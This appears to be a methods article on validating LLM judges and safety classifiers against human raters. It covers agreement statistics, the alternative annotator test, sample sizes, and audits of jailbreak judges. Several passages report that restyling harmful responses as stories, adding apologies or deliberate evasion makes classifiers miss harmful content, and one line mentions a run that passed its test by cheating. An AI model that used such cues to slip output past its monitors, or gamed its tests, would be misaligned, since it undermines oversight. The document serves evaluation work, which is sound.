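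Length explains much of the rest. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with the average rating and −0.03 with accuracy. The raters noticed many of the right features but weighted them wrongly. For example, extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast, but it hardly affected the ratings. Adding raters would have made the score more reliable, but it would still have rewarded length.

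To score reasoning with an LLM, Karvetski and colleagues split it into 60 narrower patterns, such as whether the forecaster used past data or oversimplified the situation. GPT-4o scored each pattern as absent, partly present or clearly present. Scoring 55,463 rationales cost about $400 in total. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them again, the two models agreed on whether a pattern was present with a kappa of 0.56.

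That is much higher than the human figure, but it measures agreement between two models, which may make the same mistakes. The models also answered a narrower question than the people did, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from that and how much from using software.

The LLM-based score did not always predict accuracy better, either. In a second forecasting study, people's ratings of helpfulness correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, slightly better than the LLM-based score's 0.16. The LLM-based score was better at identifying which forecasters were accurate overall (0.46 to 0.33). It also depended on a statistical model fitted to thousands of past outcomes to determine how much weight to give each pattern. Safety teams seldom have such outcomes, so they would have to choose the weights themselves.

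### Testing a scorer on damaged traces

Emmons and colleagues built an LLM judge that scores the legibility and coverage of reasoning traces from 0 to 4. To test it, they damaged traces that had led to correct answers on hard questions. They reduced legibility by encoding the text, translating it into an invented language or replacing words with nonsense. They reduced coverage by deleting paragraphs, an important step or the whole trace.

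The original traces scored close to 100% of the maximum on both legibility and coverage. Encoding and scrambling lowered the legibility scores to between 0 and 50%. Deletions lowered coverage but often left legibility high, which suggests that the judge can tell the two properties apart.

The test doesn't show how often the judge notices a gap in an individual trace. If deleting a step lowers the average score from 4 to 3, the judge may have taken one point off every trace, or it may have given a quarter of them 0 and missed the gap in the rest. The test also doesn't compare the judge with human readers, although both properties are defined by what a human reader can do. The researchers checked the judge against scores they had chosen for some handmade examples, but they had used the same examples to improve the prompt.

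Missing steps may be the hardest fault to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in reasoning about images and asked six models to find them. All six had the most trouble with omissions, as did people. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what should have been there.

In Emmons and colleagues' study, the judge gave undamaged traces from five models average scores of at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. The traces may be that good, or the judge may be too lenient about small gaps. The researchers acknowledge that their scores could overestimate how easy models are to monitor in practice. They also scored only traces that led to correct answers, so the results don't apply to a model's failures, which may matter most in a safety study.

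A team could settle some of this by giving human raters a mix of damaged and undamaged traces without telling them which are which. If the raters miss the same deleted steps as the judge, the judge is no worse than the raters it would replace, but neither is good enough to measure coverage.

### Finding the wrong step

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on validity because experts can usually tell whether a step is correct. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models wrote for olympiad problems. The work took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labels would cost $50,000.

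The experts marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or built on an earlier mistake. Under this rule, "nine times 60 is 540" is wrong if the nine came from a miscount, even though the multiplication is right. A team that wants to know whether each step follows from the previous one needs to count a step as wrong only if it contains a new mistake, and it should tell the raters and the LLM judge which rule to use.

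Pandit and colleagues then tested LLM judges on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution was correct, and finding the first mistake. They scored the judges with balanced F1, which combines the share of correct items accepted with the share of incorrect items rejected and is low if either is low.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
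| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

The weak judges accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. In Dev and colleagues' study, where experts had written a rubric, the same model graded biology answers at least as accurately as non-expert people. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a judge that can check an answer against a rubric can't necessarily find mistakes in an unfamiliar proof.

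Finding the first mistake is harder because the step that looks wrong may come after it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a mistaken step may seem plausible until its consequences appear. This difficulty matters more to a team that wants to know why a model fails than to one that reports only the share of sound solutions.

Newer models still have this problem. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested later models as judges on the same 200 solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on steps, or 85.3 with a prompt like the original, so it did no better than GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

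The researchers also tried a "jury" of three copies of a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b. Each copy listed the mistakes it found, and then either a model merged the lists or the copies debated them. The jury beat Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points at 8 to 16% of Opus's cost, though GPT-5.4 on its own apparently still did better. Combining jurors helped mostly by catching mistakes that a single juror missed. The benchmark scored only the locations of the mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the jurors explained them correctly.

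A judge's small error rate on single steps can become a large error rate on whole solutions if one rejected step fails the solution. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent. A flawless solution would pass 63% of the time if it had nine steps and 8% of the time if it had 50. A team should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on whole solutions as well as on steps.

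### Does splitting the judgement into items help?

A common way to make judgements less vague is to replace "Is this good reasoning?" with a list of specific questions. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this for an AI system that plans how to analyse data from fitness trackers. For example, if a user asks whether exercise affects their sleep, the system decides which data to use and which statistical test to run. Experts graded the plans with 33 questions, some of which applied only if an earlier question had a particular answer.

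An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered 26 of these questions. It agreed with individual experts about as often (82.4%) as the experts agreed with one another (82.2%), and it matched their majority answer 86.9% of the time. On this evidence, the judge was about as good as one more expert.

The average hides large differences between questions, however. The table shows how often the experts agreed with one another on some of them.

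| Question | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Is the statistical test clearly described? | 95.4% |
| Does the plan use appropriate columns of data? | 94.9% |
| Does the plan include a statistical test? | 94.9% |
| Overall, does the plan do what the user wanted? | 74.4% |
| Would a time frame improve the answer? | 58.5% |
| If the plan has no statistical test, would one improve it? | 56.5% |

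Experts agreed well about what was in the plan, but poorly about whether the plan needed something it left out. This is the same coverage problem as before, and asking about coverage in a separate question didn't solve it. An LLM judge could match the experts' average agreement by doing well on the easy questions, so a team should report agreement for each question.

Splitting the judgement into separate questions also raised agreement less than the best rows suggest. In the full set of expert ratings, agreement across all 26 questions was 80.2%, about six percentage points higher than on the single overall question.

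Agreement was 78.4% before seven of the original 33 questions were dropped, either because experts disagreed about them or because they rarely applied. One of the dropped questions asked whether the plan should have considered how the data were distributed, and experts agreed on it only 44.2% of the time. A statistician might think that question matters more than several that were kept. Removing questions that cause disagreement makes a rubric more reliable, but it can also remove the part that needs expertise.

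*RubricsTree* (2026) found a larger benefit for health advice. It compared a detailed, itemised rubric with general principles already used in the industry, and checked both against six medical experts. The itemised rubric raised the kappa between the automated scores and the experts from 0.43 to 0.79. Kappa rose to 1.00 for questions about a user's health data but only to 0.66 for explanations, which are closer to reasoning. The researchers were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

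Scores can also change depending on whether a judge receives the list all at once or in parts. Karvetski and colleagues normally gave GPT-4o all 60 patterns in one prompt. When they asked about each pattern separately, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same, while most changes of wording left at least 82% unchanged. They suggest that presenting related patterns together helps the model distinguish them. Heydari and colleagues grouped the questions by topic. Their judge answered each group together, then received its earlier answers before deciding whether the plan did what the user wanted.

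Most seriously, a trace can pass every item and still be wrong. In the sprint problem, a model might write "Three sprints of 60 metres is 180 metres, so the answer is 180." The multiplication is correct, but it gives the distance for one day instead of a week. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of failed maths traces contained no false equation. A detector for false equations flagged traces with the wrong plan less often than it flagged correct ones.

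Specific questions therefore make it easier to hand part of the judgement to software. It can check whether a trace cites a source, states its assumptions or uses the right data, provided the team has tested it on each question. People still have to decide which questions to include, how much each one counts and whether the approach as a whole makes sense. The evidence comes from health, forecasting and mathematics, so a team that grades other professional work should test its own list of questions before relying on it.

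As with refusals, experts should also check a random sample of the traces that the software passed. Before they see the list, they should answer an open question, whether the reasoning supports the conclusion, so that the list doesn't limit what they look for. They may find a wrong plan, a missing consideration or a run that passed its test by cheating. Assuming 15 minutes per trace and $100 an hour, having two experts each read the same 60 traces takes 30 hours in total and costs $3,000. If they find no serious faults, the rule of three puts the rate of such faults among passing traces below about 5%, assuming the experts would have noticed them. If the same fault keeps appearing, the team can add a question about it to the list and score the traces again.

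## What test shows that an automated scorer can replace raters?

After comparing its scorer with human raters, a team must decide whether the two agree closely enough for the scorer to replace the raters. According to Kim, teams usually have experts rate a convenience sample, meaning whichever responses are easiest to collect, and then calculate a single agreement figure. If the figure passes a chosen threshold, the scorer judges everything else and the team discards the human ratings. Few teams explain their choice of sample size.

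A fixed agreement threshold is too easy to meet for clear labels and nearly impossible for vague ones. The judge in *PsychoSafe* would meet a threshold of 0.60 kappa, which by convention counts as substantial agreement, for refusals, even though the two raters agreed with each other more closely than with the judge. For psychological grounding, even a judge as good as a third human rater would probably fail, because the two raters disagreed so often.

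### Human agreement as the benchmark

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) measured LLM judges against the agreement between experts. Three experts and three LLMs rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 dimensions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice.

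Across the 21 dimensions, weighted kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 between experts (median 0.58) and from 0.17 to 0.86 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro (median 0.60). If a team required a kappa of at least 0.60, it would reject the experts themselves on 12 dimensions. Looking only at the median would lead a team to approve Gemini for every dimension, including those where it barely agreed with the experts.

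Gemini tended to match the experts more closely on dimensions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers). The experts had a kappa of 0.77 on practical advice, which is easy to spot in the text, but only 0.29 on whether a response showed an understanding of the other person's experience.

But the two medians aren't quite comparable, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, while they compared the experts with one another individually. A median of three ratings is steadier than a single one, so it is easier to agree with. If single experts agree at 0.58, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of 0.81, and a fourth expert would agree with that average at about √(0.58 × 0.81) = 0.68. By this rough estimate, Gemini agreed with the experts slightly less than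 a fourth expert would have.

Each expert made 1,050 ratings, or about 50 per dimension. With evenly balanced yes-or-no labels, a kappa of 0.60 from 50 responses has a margin of error of about 0.22, so some of the spread between dimensions is probably due to chance.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids the mismatch by comparing the scorer and a human rater with the same group of other human raters. The test is meant to show whether using the scorer is as good a choice as hiring another rater.

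1. At least three people separately label the same random sample of responses, and the scorer labels it too.
2. The team leaves out one rater. For each response, it calculates the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the scorer, and the share who gave the same label as the left-out rater. For numerical scores, it uses the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. The scorer's advantage probability is the share of responses on which it matched the others at least as well as the left-out rater did. The rater's advantage probability is the share on which the rater did at least as well as the scorer. Ties count for both.
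4. The team subtracts an allowance, ε, from the rater's advantage probability because the scorer is cheaper. A t-test then shows whether the scorer's probability is significantly higher than what remains.
5. The team repeats this for every rater. It applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter, because several tests on overlapping labels produce more false positives than one.
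6. The winning rate is the share of raters whom the scorer beats. The scorer passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

The test statistic in step 4 is

t = (d − ε)/(s/√n)

where d is the rater's advantage probability minus the scorer's, s is the standard deviation of the difference across responses, and n is the number of responses. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence for the scorer.

Suppose three experts and an LLM judge label 100 responses as harmful or harmless. The experts all agree on 76, and the judge's label differs from theirs on 10 of these. On the other 24, one expert disagrees with the other two. The judge's label matches the majority on 20 of these and the lone expert on 4.

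With three experts and yes-or-no labels, the left-out expert is ahead of the judge only when all three experts agree and the judge doesn't match them. That happens on 10 responses, whichever expert the team leaves out. The judge is ahead when it matches the other two experts and the left-out expert doesn't, and every other response is a tie.

| Expert left out | Expert ahead | Judge ahead | Expert's advantage probability | Judge's advantage probability | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
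|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | < 0.001 | 0.28 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | < 0.001 | 0.07 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.90 | < 0.001 | 0.006 |

To pass with three raters, the judge must beat at least two. After the correction, this requires either the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.018 or all three to be at most 0.027. The judge beats all three raters and passes with an allowance of 0.2, but it beats only rater C and fails with an allowance of 0.1.

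### Choosing the allowance and the sample size

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd raters. They set it higher for more expensive raters because replacing them saves more. In their experiments, nearly every model failed with an allowance below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.3, so the result depends heavily on the allowance the team chooses.

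The recommendation suits safety studies poorly, because they often hire experts for the very reason that mistakes are serious. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge could contradict three unanimous experts on 13 out of 100 responses and still pass. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be. A safety team could reasonably use 0.1 even with experts, provided it fixes the number before seeing the labels.

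The test needs at least three raters. With two, it would only show which of them the scorer resembles more. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 responses were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, but 100 to 150 were typically needed with 0.1. The t-test requires at least 30 responses. At five minutes per rating, having three people rate 100 responses takes 25 hours, which costs $400 at Prolific's rate of about $16 an hour and $2,500 at $100 an hour.

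Published uses of the test are about this size. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) used three graduate students' ratings of answers to 74 questions with true presuppositions and 72 with false ones, and set the allowance at 0.15. The LLM judge clearly outperformed one student, with an advantage probability of 0.93 to the student's 0.85.

Having many raters doesn't help if each one rates very little. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters who each judged 10 pairs of texts, too few for a meaningful test of any one rater. The researchers instead reported the average advantage probability, which needs no significance test but doesn't establish whether the scorer can replace raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a newer version of the test that doesn't require raters to label the same responses, so it may suit crowd studies better.

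### Which tasks the judges passed

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten existing datasets with up to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many models passed with a simple prompt.

| Task | Raters | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service and so on | 10 crowd | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
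| Framing of climate news | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 expert | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 expert | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
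| Quality of news summaries | 3 expert | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

These models date from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current judges. The differences between tasks are more informative. On the three tasks with expert raters, models passed 2 of 18 tests even with the most generous allowance, compared with 23 of 38 on the other tasks. Expertise may not be the only reason, since the expert tasks also required more subjective judgements than counting stars.

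Results varied within tasks too. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on the two features that involve colour, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. In the emotional support task, experts answered ten questions about each reply. GPT-4o passed when the ten questions were tested together, but on only three when they were tested separately. It failed on whether the advice was safe, a question on which only two of the six models passed. The separate tests were harder to pass because each had 88 responses instead of 880.

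A small change to the prompt could also reverse the result, so a pass applies only to the model and prompt tested. Calderon and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompts and repeated the test on samples of 100 responses with three raters. GPT-4o mini's average winning rate on news summaries rose from 0 to 0.77, while GPT-4o's on emotional support fell from 0.55 to 0.03.

### How a poor scorer can pass

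The test can be far too easy to pass when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 responses are harmful, three raters label all 100 correctly, and the automated judge labels everything harmless. Each rater does better than the judge on 5 responses and ties with it on 95. Even with an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is 0.012 for every rater, so the judge beats all three and passes the test with a sensitivity of zero.

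In Calderon and colleagues' summary ratings, the three experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source article. Mistral-v3, a small open model, gave the top score 97% of the time and beat all three experts, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. The other models, which used the scale more evenly, failed the test.

A team can fix this by weighting each response by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that harmful and harmless responses count equally overall. In the example with five harmful responses, the useless judge's advantage probability then falls from 0.95 to 0.50 while each rater's stays at 1, and the judge fails. However, the weighted sample is equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted responses, below the minimum of 30, so the team would need more harmful responses before it could trust a pass.

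Errors that the raters share are harder to deal with. If all three raters read only the opening of the phishing reply and label it a refusal, a judge that makes the same mistake agrees with them, while a judge that reads the whole reply loses to every rater on that response. *AltRA-Test* notes that this limits any test that uses human labels as the reference. Its own version was less affected than the original in simulations, but no statistical method can recover a correct label that none of the raters gave.

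However, a more qualified person can recheck some of the labels. In the worked example, the judge disagreed with all three experts on 10 responses. Rechecking those at five minutes each would take under an hour and might show that the judge was right about some. To find errors that the judge and the raters share, the person would also have to recheck a random sample of the responses on which they all agreed.

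Careless raters can also make a scorer look good, because they are easy to beat. Calderon and colleagues advise teams to report how well the raters agreed and, if agreement was low, to use an allowance below 0.1 and more responses. If only one trusted expert is available, they suggest comparing both the scorer and some non-experts with that expert. A pass then means only that the scorer is a reasonable substitute for the non-experts.

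### How many positive cases a validation needs

Passing the test doesn't show how many harmful responses the scorer will miss. That depends on its sensitivity, which a team can estimate only from responses that people have labelled harmful. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a scorer that catches 90% of the harmful responses in the sample. The last column assumes that 5% of responses are harmful and that the team samples at random.

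| Positive cases | Caught by the scorer | 95% interval for sensitivity | Responses to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 400 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 4,000 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about five positive cases. If the scorer caught four of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be of almost any use. Rating 4,000 responses once each, at five minutes per response, takes 333 hours, and many safety studies have fewer than 4,000 responses in total.

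Rating a larger share of flagged responses than unflagged ones finds more harmful responses, but it overstates the scorer's sensitivity unless the results are scaled up to the full set. Suppose the scorer flags 400 of 4,000 responses. People rate 200 flagged responses and find 100 harmful, then rate 200 unflagged ones and find 2 harmful. Scaled up, that is about 200 harmful responses among the flagged and 36 among the unflagged, so the sensitivity is about 85%. The sample alone would give 100 of 102, or 98%, which is too high because the sample contains half the flagged responses but only about 6% of the unflagged ones.

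The corrected figure is still uncertain, because two harmful responses out of 200 are compatible with a rate of 0.3% to 3.6%, or between 10 and 129 missed responses. The sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 95%.

### Choosing which responses to label

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing responses into groups and sampling from each to reduce the human work needed to check LLM judges of search results.

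In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues studied the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of how reliably people and an LLM judge give similar scores to the same text. They derived a bound on the number of human labels needed to estimate it and compared seven ways of choosing the texts. Sampling from clusters of similar texts worked best. They report that this kind of selection improved precision over random choice by up to 41% in their abstract and up to 31% on their conference poster. Both figures are best cases, so a team shouldn't plan on gains that large. The bound assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which describes yes-or-no labels poorly.

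Their follow-up, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses other LLMs to choose the sample. They had several models score every response and measured how closely the judge agreed with those models overall. They then drew 20 random subsets and sent people the one where that agreement was closest to the overall figure. The idea is that a subset that represents the judge's agreement with other models well will probably also represent its agreement with people.

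Across 15 sets of human ratings, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. But it beat random choice in only 53.8% of single attempts, and with 50 labels it had no clear advantage. A team validates a judge once, so it could easily do worse than it would have with random choice. The savings are also modest at ordinary pay. In the paper's example, the method saves 25 five-minute labels, which are worth $1,042 at the $500 an hour the paper assumes for a specialist doctor, but $125 at $60 an hour.

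For most safety studies, random sampling is still the safer choice. It lets the team calculate ordinary confidence intervals and later reuse the ratings to correct the scorer's results. A sample chosen with the help of other models may also miss errors that all the models share.

### What a validation report should contain

Readers need more than the final verdict to judge a validation. Calderon and colleagues ask teams to report the raters' background, training and guidelines, their agreement with one another, the reason for the allowance, and the advantage probability of every scorer compared. A safety team should also report the sensitivity and specificity for each criterion, with intervals, and where the responses came from. The table gives possible entries for the worked example, assuming most of the experts called 40 of the 100 responses harmful.

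| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | Three biologists with doctorates, working separately after 50 minutes of training |
| Agreement among raters | Pairs of raters agreed on 84% of responses (kappa 0.67) |
| Test result | Beat three of three raters with an allowance of 0.2, fixed in advance; average advantage probability 0.90 |
| Harmful responses | Judge caught 30 of 40 (75%, interval 60% to 86%) |
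| Harmless responses | Judge passed 56 of 60 (93%, interval 84% to 97%) |
| Other criteria | Not tested, so people score the usefulness of each response |
| Scorer | Exact model version, settings and full prompt |
| Sample | 100 responses drawn at random from the study's 5,000, none of them used to write the prompt |

This judge beat every expert but still missed a quarter of the harmful responses, which the verdict alone would not have shown. With the full report, a team could keep the judge and adjust its reported rate of harmful responses for the ones it misses, or have people check more of the responses it labels harmless.

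## When does a validated scorer give wrong results?

A validation covers only responses like those in its sample. If a team uses the scorer on a new model, or on the same model under attack, the responses may differ from the ones people checked, and the scorer may make more mistakes. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

A scorer can become less accurate when the share of harmful responses changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and passes 95% of harmless ones. If 20% of all responses are harmful, 82% of the responses it flags are harmful. If a safer model gives harmful responses only 2% of the time, that figure falls to 27%, because there are far more harmless responses to flag by mistake. The judge would then report a harmful rate of 6.7%, over three times the true rate.

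### An audit of four judges

In practice the error rates change too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four kinds of attack. It compared human labels with the verdicts of four trained classifiers used as judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

The main comparison used 2,746 of the 6,642 labelled responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on this set, and the judges did little better. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

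Accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged as few as 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Plain requests were among the hardest to judge for the Llama model, so a team can't assume that a scorer is reliable when no attack is used. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall.

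Accuracy also varied by topic, rising to an average of 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The researchers released these requests as a more reliable benchmark, but they chose them by the judges' accuracy on the same data, so accuracy in a new study may be lower. The benchmark also leaves out the harms that scorers judge least accurately.

Moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem. Researchers can test a scorer without a cut-off by calculating how often it gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5. On the Llama model's responses, JailJudge's result was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

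These errors inflate attack success rates. The researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. Several rates fell considerably, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction.

### How the audit chose its responses

The same judges would perform much better on an ordinary mix of responses. People labelled only the responses that a fifth classifier, StrongREJECT, had flagged, so every harmless response in the audit was one that StrongREJECT had misclassified.

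Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses as harmful, of which 220 are, and misses 30 harmful ones among the rest (all assumed numbers). It labels about 92% of the 10,000 correctly. In a sample of flagged responses that is half harmful and half harmless, it labels exactly half correctly, because it labeled them all harmful. A judge that gave the same labels as StrongREJECT would get the same two scores.

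The audit is still relevant, because a study's success rate depends on which responses the scorer flags. It shows that once StrongREJECT has flagged a response, checking it with one of these four judges adds little. Nobody read the responses StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the audit can't show how many of those were harmful, and the corrected success rates could be too low.

The paper also reverses the percentages of harmful and harmless responses in its dataset. It reports 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. People confirmed only about 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged.

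Most responses seem to have only one human label, which adds some noise. If people mislabelled 5% of both the harmful and the harmless responses, about 19% of those labelled harmful would actually be harmless. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced set. Noise of that size can't explain accuracies below 60%, but different definitions might explain part of the gap. The raters counted useless attempts to comply as harmful, and the classifiers may have learned a different rule.

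The audit did not test general-purpose models with carefully written prompts, and such judges can make the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a trained classifier flagged too many responses, while LLM judges scoring the same responses missed too many that should have been flagged. Correcting for precision lowered the success rate measured with the classifier by about 16%. The correction could not fix the LLM judges' errors, because multiplying by precision only removes false positives. The paper recommends classifiers over LLM judges, but the classifiers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so badly that neither type is a safe default.

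### Changes of style

A scorer can label a response differently when its style changes but its meaning doesn't. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had a language model rewrite them in three styles: bullet points, formal news and storytelling. A person labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels and agreed with at least 99% of those labels in every style. The table shows how four classifiers labelled the storytelling version, with counts calculated from the published rates.

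| Classifier | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points. It would have labeled 55% of the original responses harmful but only 39% of the stories, although half of each set was harmful. A model that often answers in stories could therefore look safer than one that gives the same information as a list. WildGuard's increase from one miss to six is small enough to be chance.

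Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers, so a change of style doesn't always reduce accuracy. Deliberate attempts to deceive the classifiers did much more damage than changes of style. One such attempt made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original responses, miss all 50 harmful responses.

Apologies are a particular problem because models often apologise when they refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 LLM judges to compare a response with an otherwise identical copy that opened with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, and most of the other judges also tended to prefer it.

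The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Changing which response the judge read first moved the win rate by up to 29 points, so a team that uses paired comparisons should have the judge score each pair in both orders.

Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* still found judges that reacted to a sentence of refusal and not to the content after it. The phishing reply has the same structure. Replies like this also fooled a careful human rater twice.

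A scorer can pass ordinary validation by relying on superficial cues. If nearly all the harmless responses in the sample apologise and none of the harmful ones do, a judge can match human labels almost perfectly just by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed best with people were not necessarily the ones least affected by such cues. To test for this, a team can take 50 responses that people have already labelled, make one copy of each with an apology added and another rewritten as a story, and run the scorer on both copies. Adding an apology doesn't change the correct label, so a person only needs to check the story versions quickly.

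### Judges that are lenient in the same way

Some errors appear in every judge a team tries. Afrasyab's four LLM judges accepted between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of the 50 medical answers. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, who accepted 52%, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other, who accepted 70%.

The two clinicians may have had different policies. One doctor might want the model to ask for the missing information before it advises, while another might accept conditional advice with a warning. If so, the team has to choose a policy before it can say how lenient the judges are.

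Afrasyab also tried several ways to combine the judges' votes. The table compares them with the stricter clinician.

| An answer passes if | Passed, but clinician rejected | Failed, but clinician accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 accepts it | 17 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 accepts it | 9 | 2 | 0.55 |
| At least two of the four judges accept it | 16 | 1 | 0.30 |
| At least three accept it | 12 | 3 | 0.39 |
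| All four accept it | 8 | 3 | 0.56 |

Accepting an answer on two votes did barely better than GPT-5.5 alone, because voting can't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Requiring all four votes halved the number of wrongly accepted answers, but Grok alone did about as well. Unanimity probably helped because it is stricter, and a stricter prompt for a single judge might have done the same at a quarter of the price. With only 50 answers, the confidence intervals for these kappas overlap heavily.

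Of the 33 distinct prompts behind the 50 answers, 14 could still be answered after the deletion, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks where caution wasn't relevant. These faults in the test material don't explain the judges' leniency, though. The judges accepted 21 percentage points more answers than the majority of the human raters did, and the gap grew to 29 points on clinical questions that really lacked information.

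A model used as a judge may also favour its own answers. GPT-5.5 labelled only 14% of its own answers overconfident, compared with 30% for the other three judges. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was generally lenient. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated that it still favoured its own answers by about 10 points, but the effect was not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Excluding a model from the panel that judges it has little downside, so teams should do it anyway.

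### When a panel of judges helps

The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The design effect applies to correlated judges as it does to repeated responses, so a panel is worth fewer independent judges than it contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The correlation among the judges was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were right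 only 91% of the time.

The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one dataset (72.0% vs. 71.8%) and clearly less accurate on another (77.7% vs. 84.2%), where the weaker judges outvoted the best one.

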